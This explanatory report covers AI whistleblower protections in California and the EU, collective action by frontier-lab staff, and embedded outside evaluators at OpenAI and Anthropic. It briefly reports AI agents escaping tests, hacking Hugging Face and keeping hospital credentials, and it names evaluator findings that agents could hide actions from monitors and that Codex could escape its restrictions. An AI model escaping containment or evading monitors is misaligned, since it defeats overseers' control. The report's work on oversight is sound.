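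The directive covers former employees, job applicants, shareholders and contractors' staff as well as employees. An evaluator who discovers a breach at an AI company could therefore qualify as a whistleblower, which is impossible under SB 53. A breach can be something that defeats a rule's purpose without strictly violating it. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers it, so they keep their protection even if an investigation later clears the company.

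They can go straight to a public authority without telling their employer first. The authority must acknowledge the report within seven days, follow up diligently, and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel with similar deadlines, and may have an outside organisation run it. If a developer chose METR for this, an employee's report to METR would count as an internal report and have legal protection.

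The directive's chapter on *Protection Measures* (2020) also makes retaliation easier to prove than it is in California. Once an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to justify what it did. Disclosing a trade secret is lawful if the person reasonably believed it was necessary to reveal a breach. No employment contract or arbitration agreement can take these rights away.

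Employees who go to the press have a harder time keeping legal protection. In their online guide to the directive, Koivula and Koch explain that employees who go public stay protected if they have already reported the matter and nobody took adequate action in time. They can also go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public, or that the authority is likely to expose them to retaliation or is colluding with the company. Koch founded AIWI and Koivula works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, so both want insiders to come forward, but they describe publicity as a last resort. They also note that countries have written the rule differently.

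They also consider it unclear whether a report about risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. The European Commission faces a similar doubt over the AI Act's research exemption, but the employee may be in a stronger position. Officials would have to establish that the act covered the test before they could punish OpenAI, while an employee trying to keep their job would have to show only that it was reasonable to think it did.

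National laws do not always meet the directive's requirements. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* cites two recent reports of serious flaws in every member state, and concern about a German ruling that limits protection for people who report to outside authorities. The Commission found widespread problems in 2024 but has not challenged any country over the substance of its law.

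The Commission's AI Office also launched its own reporting tool in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which people can send documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, adds that the office aims to decide within fourteen working days whether it is the right body to handle a report.

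A Californian can also use this tool, but generally gets confidentiality and not the directive's protection from dismissal, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). Three officials receive all the reports and need the sender's consent to share identifying information with anyone else. AIWI, which advised on the tool's policies and is enthusiastic about it, admits that it cannot check how well the confidentiality works in practice. For an employee at an American lab, staying anonymous may still be worth more than a right to sue after being fired.

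### One engineer and four recipients

Suppose a safety engineer at a large developer in San Francisco reads the company's public account of an incident. The company wrote that an agent had escaped from a test but lost its outside access within an hour, and that there had never been a serious wider risk. The engineer, whose job includes investigating such incidents, has logs showing that the agent kept valid passwords to a hospital network for four days. The engineer gives these facts to a manager, an invited evaluator (over a private messaging app), California's attorney general and a journalist.

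| Recipient | Protected | Not protected | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | A report that the company's account is materially misleading, under SB 53 and section 1102.5 | A complaint that identifies no violation or catastrophic danger | Whether this incident involved a "catastrophic risk" |
| Invited evaluator | Nothing under either California law | Using a channel the company had not approved, or revealing trade secrets | Whether the federal immunity applies if the evaluator passes the facts to an official |
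| Attorney general | The report, under both California laws, and any trade secrets in it if the engineer sends it in confidence | Breaking into systems to get evidence | Whether a particular job makes someone a "covered employee" |
| Journalist | Very little, unless the engineer is acting with colleagues over working conditions | Disclosing confidential information, even if it is true and important | Whether firing someone over an urgent public warning would violate public policy |

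When writing to the manager, the engineer should quote the misleading sentence and give the dates in the logs. Work Lawyers warns that section 1102.5 doesn't cover general complaints about management. "I'm uncomfortable with our post" might not be covered, while "we told the public one hour and it was four days" probably would be. A judge must find the engineer's belief that the company broke the law reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong.

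The engineer could easily assume that talking to the evaluator is safe, because the company invited the evaluator in and the evaluator may understand the logs better than anyone else. If a manager had approved the conversation, the engineer could cite the approval to show that they broke no rule. That defence depends on the company's permission, which the researchers OpenAI fired in October say they had. A whistleblower law would protect the engineer even if the company had forbidden the conversation.

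Talking to the evaluator could also weaken the engineer's retaliation claim over the report to the manager. If the company fired the engineer a week after that report, it would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. It could cite the unapproved conversation on a private app about confidential logs as an independent reason. Using disappearing messages would further weaken the engineer's position.

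Going to the attorney general may be a safer way to help the evaluator. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers private ones. If the company had given the evaluator the same false account, the engineer could report that as a possible violation, and the attorney general could ask both sides about it. The office may pass the report to the legislature, the governor or other agencies, but nobody can obtain it through a state public-records request.

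An engineer who talks to a journalist has to rely mostly on secrecy. A California judge cannot hold a reporter in contempt for refusing to name a source, but the company can still search its own systems and fire whoever it thinks talked. Section 1102.5 protects an employee whom the company wrongly suspects of going to the government, but not one whom it wrongly suspects of going to the press.

In Dublin, an engineer with the same logs would have a better case. An agent with working passwords to a hospital could be an imminent danger to the public, so the law might protect even the conversation with the journalist. The company would probably argue that the danger had passed once the passwords stopped working, and the engineer would then need to show that people had reported the problem and nobody had dealt with it properly.

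### After the report

None of these laws lets an employee order an investigation. In California, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. The law does not require the attorney general to open a case or even reply to an employee. European employees can expect an authority to follow up and tell them the result, but the authority decides how far to investigate. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, argued before SB 53 passed that what the state does with a warning may be more important than protecting the person who gives it.

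Protection from retaliation also comes mainly after a company has retaliated. A company can take away an employee's badge and laptop in an afternoon, cutting off the access that made them useful to an investigator. A researcher on an H-1B work visa who loses their job usually has no more than 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Temporary orders under SB 53 could help if a judge acted quickly, but a company that has to take an employee back can still leave them out of important meetings.

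Final judgments can take far longer. UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, who wrote research for the bank's clients, in 2012. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, arguing that the bank had punished him for reporting pressure to skew his research. He won before a jury in 2017, lost on appeal, and won at the Supreme Court in 2024. In 2025, thirteen years after his dismissal, the appeals court overturned the jury's verdict again and ordered a new trial.

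The best figures on how often employees win come from *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly's study of more than 700 decisions from the same act's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the initial government investigation and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. These figures are old, and Congress has since given employees more time to file. They also don't show how many employees accepted a settlement, which may suit an employee well even though nobody rules on what the company did.

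Moberly's explanation for the low rates is that officials and judges often rejected Sarbanes-Oxley claims on narrow legal grounds, such as whether the act covered that employer or that kind of report, before they considered why the company had fired the person. Many employees therefore never got to use the act's favourable burden of proof, which is much the same as the one in California's SB 53. A company's lawyers could argue over several of SB 53's definitions in the same way, starting with whether the employee was responsible for the right kind of risk.

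From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed under SB 53. The yearly report should give outsiders their first official evidence of whether AI employees use the law, but it does not have to include how many whistleblowers later lost their jobs.

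## How much leverage do AI workers have when they act together?

Whistleblower laws mostly protect employees individually. Employees who act together can rely on the company's need for their work. Managers can easily dismiss one researcher, but dismissing two hundred would stop the research.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this kind of power in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People in an organisation that is getting worse can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. Managers listen to voice partly because they fear exit, so a complaint carries more weight if the people making it have somewhere else to go. But when leaving is too easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty can keep them there long enough to press for change.

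Hirschman saw that leaving an organisation doesn't let people escape its failures when those failures affect everybody. A driver can escape a car's faults by switching to another make, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. People in the official's position may stay too long because each thinks things would be worse without them. AI researchers who fear that their industry could cause a catastrophe are in much the same position.

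### Where the leverage comes from

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, surveyed six years of campaigning by AI researchers and engineers. He analysed them first as a community of experts whose shared beliefs give them authority with officials, then as workers bargaining with their employers. He concluded that their successes depended on a coherent shared culture and on companies competing for a small supply of skilled people.

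The shared culture has probably weakened since then because the companies have grown so fast. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, and more than 10,000 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn by July 2026. Skilled people are still scarce, but AI now does more of their work. Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An engineer who refuses to write a piece of code has less power if a model will write it anyway. For now, this may increase the leverage of the few people who direct the models and can tell when they are wrong, but it also leaves fewer people able to halt a project by walking out.

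Staff also have leverage because of what they know. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan studied a decade of collective action by workers over AI. They divided the handling of a harm into three steps: somebody identifies it, somebody decides what to do, and the company responds. Workers protest when they think the company has got one of these steps wrong. They argue that they deserve a say because the system affects them, because they should control what their labour produces, or because they know the system first-hand.

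Researchers at AI companies rely heavily on the last of these claims, but each usually sees only a small part of the system. This can happen even if the company hides nothing. At OpenAI, different staff saw the warning signs in May and in June, and neither group knew enough to lead a revolt, even if it had wanted to.

Journalists and politicians take insiders seriously, which gives staff influence even if their managers ignore them. That influence may fade as more insiders speak out. In the essay he published on leaving OpenAI in October 2026, David Robinson admitted that announcements like his had become "something of a cliché", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

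Managers probably fear the threat to join a rival most, but it is poorly suited to somebody worried about the pace of AI, because a researcher who changes companies speeds up the new employer. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that removing any one company from the race would slow progress by less than 10%, because most of its staff and computing power would go elsewhere.

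Finally, leaving can be expensive. Employees receive much of their pay as shares that vest, or become theirs, only after a set period. In September 2026, The Irish Times, carrying a New York Times article, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year. Staff who quit or lost their jobs before their shares vested would miss that sale, which gave those still at the companies a reason not to start a scandal before it.

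### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

The strongest show of force by AI workers so far came in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff defeated the board that was supposed to oversee the company. The board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday. By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter demanding that every director resign and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, return. They warned that they might otherwise leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary that the two men were going to run. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the director whose memos had helped bring about the dismissal, and Altman was back within days.

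Most of the usual obstacles to acting together had disappeared. Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them, so nobody risked unemployment by signing. Senior executives signed too. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was in danger. The demand was simple, and everyone could watch the number of signatures rise. As nearly everyone at the company signed, refusing became riskier than signing.

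The signatories complained, fairly, that the board had given them no written evidence for its accusations, but they asked for the directors to resign rather than for an independent investigation. The outgoing directors, not the signatories, secured the WilmerHale review.

Employees have used their greatest power so far to protect an executive from his board. This does not show that the staff opposed scrutiny, since many of them probably thought that four directors were about to destroy the company and would not explain why. But employees will often have an interest in protecting a chief executive, because a board investigation can endanger the share price and the next product, in which they have a stake.

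### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace such development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

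The letter gained signatures quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list made on the first day, contains 1,134 signatures, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reported 1,324 soon afterwards. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Two campaign groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

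Outsiders can only estimate what share of the staff signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a calculation by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Did the company endorse the letter? | Did its chief executive sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Yes | Yes |
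| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | Not at the time | No |

The signatories made up about 4% of the companies' combined staff. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI later fired, guessed 8–10% in a post that thezvi quoted. The letter had nearly 1,400 signatures by then, but most of the difference must come from a smaller estimate of how many people the companies employ. On either estimate, at least nine in ten employees did not sign. The signatories were unusually senior, though, and a chief scientist is harder to replace than a salesperson.

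The letter was most useful for showing people at rival companies what the others thought. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many people in the industry thought it might have to slow down, but no company could do so alone without falling behind. Researchers who believe that rival companies would never stop have little reason to argue that their own should. A public list of names gives them some evidence that those rivals might.

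The signatories did not get what they asked for, at least in the first few months. Dugan reported in October, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, that the United States had brushed aside calls for a global body to set safety standards. The signatories also had no obvious way to punish the government for refusing. None of them threatened to stop working, and a strike would have hurt their employers, who mostly agreed with them.

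### Coxon and the others who left

Jacob Coxon was one of the signatories. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reported that he had told his bosses at Anthropic about his worries and considered moving to a safety role there, but decided that even safety work would make him "complicit in the race". On 8 September he resigned publicly and left the industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

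People had resigned from AI companies with warnings before. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote on leaving that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was going, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning had so much more effect. Timing probably helped, since a summer of escaped agents had made the danger easier to imagine. Coxon also named both companies and accused them of acting irresponsibly. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, when they start to vest after six. That made it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for Anthropic, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

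Colleagues who kept their jobs also supported him. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind posted similar warnings that week. Coxon's exit seems to have made it easier for others to speak, whereas Hirschman worried that exit reduces voice within an organisation.

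Employees also organised in private. According to The Irish Times, a dozen employees across several companies described group chats and dinners about how to raise awareness of the risks, and some staff were urging top executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She suggested that people considering resignation should also ask how to use their leverage if they stay. The coalition's aim is closer to a demand for scrutiny than *Pacing the Frontier* was, because outsiders can check whether a company has kept a specific commitment. However, nobody has reported that the coalition has changed a company's decision.

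Executives responded within days. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, and the leaders of several competitors quickly agreed. At the end of the month, AI executives signed a non-binding safety pledge with President Trump, which TechCrunch described as apparently rushed.

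Coxon was only partly responsible for this. Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so he was already sympathetic, and OpenAI had just received a letter from Senator Hawley. But the staff's reaction made it hard for executives to say nothing that week. Also on 12 September, Altman promised outside safety auditors "employee-like access", the closest that mass pressure from AI staff came to producing outside scrutiny in 2026. The promise covered future work and did not reopen the investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

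Politicians responded too. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quoted alarmed reactions from the Republican Ted Cruz and the left-wing independent Bernie Sanders. Congress had not passed a law in response by early December.

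New York's city council moved faster. Its speaker, Julie Menin, asked Coxon to testify on 5 October about a package of bills. One would give whistleblowers part of any fine the city recovered from an AI company. Coxon told the council that a "kill switch" for dangerous systems might help in the short term but that the industry needed to slow down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. SpaceX's AI unit did not attend, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena.

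A former employee's testimony had therefore helped to make the companies answer questions in public, though they did not have to answer fully. When OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, was asked about the three researchers the company had fired, she said she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether they were fired for sharing information. A company can satisfy a request to appear by sending someone who does not know the facts, which is one reason investigators ask for documents and named witnesses.

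Coxon was also of limited use as a witness to any particular failure. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals. He worried that competition would force it to do so later. This is a reasonable argument for regulation, but it gives an investigator nothing to look for at Anthropic.

David Robinson, who knew OpenAI's safety process from the inside, wrote an essay that blamed the company's culture more than any one decision. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argued that developers should run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, and that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. OpenAI answered that it was already expanding its work with outside evaluators. Josh Engels, a Google research scientist who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, also resigned in 2026.

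Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. He explained in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. According to *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026), he wanted companies to report accidents and near misses, disclose how far they had automated their own research, and let independent assessors confirm that they met minimum standards. Far fewer people noticed his departure than Coxon's, but it may do more for outside investigations, because evaluators need people who know how an AI company stores its logs and where its monitoring tends to fail. Benton cannot pass on Anthropic's secrets, but he can use that general experience in METR's work for years.

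### Why so few asked for an investigation of their own employer

More than a thousand people signed a letter about the pace of AI. No comparable group of OpenAI employees publicly asked for a wider investigation after the METR and Redwood report came out in August, though the report stated its limits at the front. The people who pressed for more outside access, such as Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, did so mostly inside the company and in small numbers.

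One explanation is that executives approved of the first request. Signature rates were higher at the companies whose leaders showed more support, which fits this explanation. But Anthropic also tends to attract people who worry about AI risk, so it might have had the highest rate anyway. The timing also counts against the explanation. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, Amodei's name was missing when its author first saw the letter, so many employees had signed before they could see that he agreed, though they could have known that other senior colleagues were signing.

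The same post gives a 30% chance to a theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the letter. There is no public evidence for that, and the companies had reason to like the letter even if they weren't behind it, because binding rules for everyone would let them slow down without losing customers to a rival.

Personal risk is another possible reason. On the first day's list for *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (about 24%) were anonymous, even though executives had also signed. Some of the anonymous signatories may have wanted to avoid publicity rather than hide from their managers. The Hill reported that six of the 13 people (46%) behind the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter, which criticised the companies themselves, had stayed anonymous. Thirteen people are too few for a precise comparison, but one would expect a higher share if criticising an employer is more frightening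 than petitioning a government.

Lack of facts explains less than it first seems to. Anyone who follows AI could judge whether it was moving too fast, while only a few people at OpenAI knew how staff had handled the alert in June. But once the two reports came out on 26 August, any employee could read that nobody outside the company had examined its response. Employees also don't need to know the whole truth to ask for an inquiry, since the purpose of an inquiry is to find it out.

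The wording of the request also affected who would sign. The Decoder observed that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* disagreed with one another, and their comments confirm it. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, did not know whether AI development would ever need to slow. His colleague Leo Gao called the race "deadly" and thought that survival depended on slowing it. Both could sign because the text did not commit them to either view. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a much stronger response, complained that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean anything from a hacked company to the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was the right choice, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. A demand for an investigation has to be more specific about what the investigators will examine,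 and each detail gives some colleagues a reason not to sign.

However, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter earlier in 2026 urging their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing to let it use the company's technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

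That letter was specific and concerned decisions that the signatories' bosses were making at the time, but it opposed the Pentagon and accused nobody at their companies of wrongdoing. The facts were also already in the newspapers. *Pacing the Frontier* blamed competition in general. A demand to investigate the Hugging Face hack would have implied that identifiable managers, perhaps the signatory's own, had made bad decisions and could not be trusted to examine them. This seems the best explanation for the difference, although it overlaps with personal risk, since accusing a manager is also what makes signing dangerous.

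If that is right, staff could collect more signatures by asking for investigations before they know whom to blame. Their letter could ask the company to admit outside investigators after every serious incident, on terms fixed in advance. It would accuse nobody, but the terms would still apply to the signatories' own managers after the next incident.

### Can responsible people make up an irresponsible company?

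Sceptics doubt that good intentions among the staff make much difference. *Pacing the Frontier* could be a sign that the people building AI will refuse to do anything reckless, or just that they will keep building it despite their worries.

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the sceptical argument with a deliberately crude example. A company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. If it considers only money, the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. If its value is also proportional to its market share, it keeps 90% of that value on average by taking the risk and 80% by avoiding it. So the company would take the risk even if every employee would rather lose the market share.

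The essay then suggests how a company might get its employees to go along with this without anyone planning it. It may hire people who honestly believe the risk is small, because those who think it is large do not apply or do not pass the interviews. It may divide information so that no team sees enough to be alarmed, and it may replace anyone who refuses. A researcher who expects to be replaced by someone who will do the same work may conclude that refusing would lose them their job without reducing the danger. If everyone reasons this way, the work continues even though all of them would have preferred to stop it together.

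An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao replied. He agreed that selective hiring was very real, since many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI and others leave because of the stress. He guessed that most of his colleagues did not take the danger seriously, and he had heard people justify their work by saying that somebody else would do it otherwise. But he doubted that dividing information made much difference, since teams in any large company stop talking to each other without being told to. He also did not think OpenAI fired people for caring about extinction, though he considered Leopold Aschenbrenner's case too complicated to count. He wrote this before the company dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, whose case is also disputed.

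In his account, ordinary management matters more than punishment. People get promotions and resources for work that obviously helps the company, so safety research does better if it also improves a product or prevents an embarrassment. A company can discourage dissent this way without firing anyone, and no whistleblower law would apply.

Another reply to the essay challenges its assumption that the employees secretly want the company to stop. Many of them think their company's survival makes the world safer, because it spends more on safety than its rivals would and can use its influence to argue for good laws. That could be true of one company but not of all of them, yet people at several competing companies seem to believe it about their own. An employee who believes this has a sincere reason to oppose an investigation, because a scandal might put a worse company in the lead.

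The strongest objection to the sceptics is that AI workers have already overcome the problem of acting together. In November 2023, OpenAI employees could threaten to quit together because they could see how many colleagues had signed and Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Staff who wanted an investigation could copy part of this with a pledge that takes effect only when enough colleagues have joined. For example, the researchers who run a company's most dangerous tests could agree that, if half the team signs, they will stop running them until outsiders have examined the last accident. Such a team may have only a few dozen members, which makes agreement easier to reach than in a company of 10,000. It would have to act while the company still needs people to run those tests.

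## Do companies change their rules, and can standing outside access replace staff pressure?

OpenAI once changed its rules for departing staff in less than a week. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked people who left to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, refused to sign, risking equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

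Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. On 22 May Piper published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. She also described letters pressing employees to sign within seven days. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company unless the promise was mutual.

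This was an easy concession. OpenAI said it had never used the power, so it lost little by giving it up, and keeping it would have put off recruits. Piper also had the papers, so the company could not dispute their contents. But the change mattered for later protests because former employees could now criticise OpenAI without risking their savings.

### The four principles of 2024

Two weeks later, in *A Right to Warn*, Hilton and colleagues asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies have come closest to accepting the principle that they should not use contracts to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding money an employee has already earned. OpenAI had just dropped its non-disparagement clause. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also banned disparagement, and said people who had signed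 them were free to raise safety concerns. California's SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects.

The signatories also wanted a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Companies have provided perhaps half of this, since staff at OpenAI and Anthropic can report anonymously, but their reports go to compliance staff or an executive and not to any independent expert. The letter did not lead to OpenAI's hotline, which opened two months earlier.

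Under another principle, companies would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Practice is uneven. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning while still working there. At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak praised the company for letting him criticise it and later lost his job, though OpenAI denies that his criticism was the reason. The trade secret condition causes much of the difficulty, since the employer usually decides what counts as a trade secret.

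Under the last and most demanding principle, a company would not retaliate against someone who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed. OpenAI's policy, by contrast, treats leaks to the media as misconduct. A company that accepted this principle would let employees decide when to reveal its secrets, which executives have an obvious reason to refuse even if they sincerely care about safety.

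### Evaluators move into the offices

In 2026 some companies began to offer a version of the independent expert body the signatories had wanted, in the form of embedded evaluators. These are outside safety researchers with standing access to a company's offices, staff and systems.

Evaluators had previously worked on much tighter terms. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol remotely under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's own risk report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could likewise have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it did neither.

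OpenAI tried a closer arrangement with outside evaluators from 21 July to 11 August, separately from the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Escorts accompanied them, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building.

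They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to escape its restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they did not verify this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR said that the company had redacted some findings, Hindustan Times reported. The two groups had no right to disclose the redactions independently, so readers cannot tell which findings are missing. A detailed account of how to evade a monitor could help an attacker or an AI agent do it, which is a good reason to keep some findings private but not to hide how much is missing.

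On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators in Anthropic. Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Both companies had to turn these promises into contracts. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

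Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the result on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that they defined beforehand, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

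Only METR has these terms. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but have less access than METR.

OpenAI's offer in November was smaller. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert the methods meant to keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week check of the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run.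 Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns.

| Arrangement | People and time | Subject | Staff they can talk to | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Two people, three weeks | Monitoring of OpenAI's own agents | Some technical staff | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions independently |
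| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices | Staff generally, except on excluded subjects | Its own assessments, including criticism of redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Approved staff, and others once OpenAI is involved | Two reports; OpenAI cannot request a cut just because a finding is unfavourable |
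| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | A team, six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI approved | Findings, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI's contracts with its assessors fall short of what it promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams as well. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. thezvi welcomed the projects but pointed out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

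That last omission matters most to employees. A researcher at OpenAI who believes managers ignored a promised safeguard could find that none of the assessors working there has the job of looking into it.

OpenAI replied, correctly, that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and it was not obliged to admit four groups at once. But it did not need an industry standard to let assessors read Slack, since Altman had already promised them access like an employee's.

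### The first test at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the first large study under its new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors. They estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

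METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress down. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

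Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on some of the points they would most like to check. But METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, so outsiders have some idea of what is missing, unlike readers of the report on the summer pilot at OpenAI.

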